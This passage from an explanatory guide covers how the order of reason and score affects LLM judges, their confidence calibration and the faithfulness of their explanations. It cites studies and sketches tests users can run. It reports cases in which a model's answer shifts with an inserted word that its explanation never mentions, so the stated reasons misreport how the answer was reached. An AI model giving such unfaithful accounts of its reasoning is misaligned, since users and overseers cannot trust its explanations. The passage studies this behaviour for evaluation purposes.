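The check is more informative if both chatbots make a prediction. The user asks each of them what average score the first chatbot would give the list with clarifying sentences, then has the first chatbot score that version ten times. If the first chatbot predicts 93, the other predicts 87 and the average is 92, this suggests that the first has some information about how it scores. One close prediction could be luck, so the user would need to repeat the test with several changes to the list.

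### Asking for the reason before the score

These checks all apply to a reason given after the score. The user could instead ask for the reason first, so that it could affect the score. Researchers have studied the order mainly in LLM judges, and they haven't found either order to be consistently better.

In early studies, asking a model to explain its ratings made little difference or helped somewhat. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings matched human ratings at least as well when it also had to explain them as when it gave only a number, whether the explanation came before or after the rating. An explanation that comes after the rating can't have improved it, so the researchers suggested that a model gives ratings that are easier to explain when the prompt says it will have to explain them. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their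 Own Stories?* (2024) found that asking for an explanation had a negligible effect on ratings of stories.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that ratings from an open model with 32 billion parameters agreed better with human annotations when the model gave the score before the explanation. The researchers needed hundreds of thousands of ratings but only used the scores, so this order also let them stop each reply early, cutting its length from about 150 tokens to 10. They used a three-point scale, though, and the order might matter more for scores out of 100.

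Other studies measure consistency, which isn't the same as accuracy. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that GPT-4o's grades were more consistent across languages when it also had to explain them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were less consistent on easy comparisons when they didn't explain their reasoning before the verdict, but on hard comparisons some of the strongest models did as well or better without explaining first.

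The same study also had judges write their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistency by 16.1% on one measure and 11.0% on another. A user could do something similar by asking the chatbot, before it sorts any words, what it will deduct points for, and then comparing its scores with that rule. The evidence-locking protocol described earlier is stricter because it also fixes the judge's notes before any scoring.

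Dropping the reasoning can change many individual verdicts. When GPT-4.1 gave its verdict without reasoning in one of Yorke's setups, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns. That setup also left out several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may account for only part of the difference. The result doesn't show which verdicts were better.

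The meaning of a stated confidence score depends on how much the model has written before giving it. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that a score given before any reasoning estimates whether the model will be able to answer the question, while a score given afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that later estimates were usually better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gains were modest, and the largest were in maths.

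This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that asking for confidence first reduced overconfidence on exam questions. Both findings may hold, because that method asked for the confidence and the answer separately, and the effect may depend on the task. More writing before the score can also make the score less reliable. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that a confidence score may reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning is rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

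### Whether a reason that comes first is more faithful

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders directly, on classification questions instead of scores. It tested 75 models by inserting a random adjective or adverb into a question and checking whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one case, a model judged whether a description of a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Inserting "greyish" to describe a building changed the model's answer from "maybe" to "yes", but its explanation never mentioned the word.

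Explanations given before the answer were no more faithful than those given after it. Larger models gave more faithful explanations, but the researchers note that these were common-sense tasks, on which the most natural explanation is often the right one. A capable model could do well without reporting how it reached its answer.

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, and the distinction explains the result. A reason is causally faithful if the answer depends on the reason's text, so the reason must come before the answer. A reason can have explanatory faithfulness, the sense used so far in the word-sorting example, whether it comes before or after the answer.

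Putting the reason before the score doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness. The experiments on stored confidence signals suggest that the model may have assessed the list before it starts writing the reason. The reason and the score will then match even if changing the reason wouldn't change the score.

A user can test this by supplying the reason. In ten new chats, the user pastes the sorted list with the comment "Many of these words are ambiguous without context" and asks for a score. In ten others, the comment is "Each of these words has one clear meaning". If the averages are 78 and 91 (again invented), the comment affects the score. If both are 85, it probably doesn't. However, a chatbot may give more or less weight to a reason it has written itself than to one supplied by the user.
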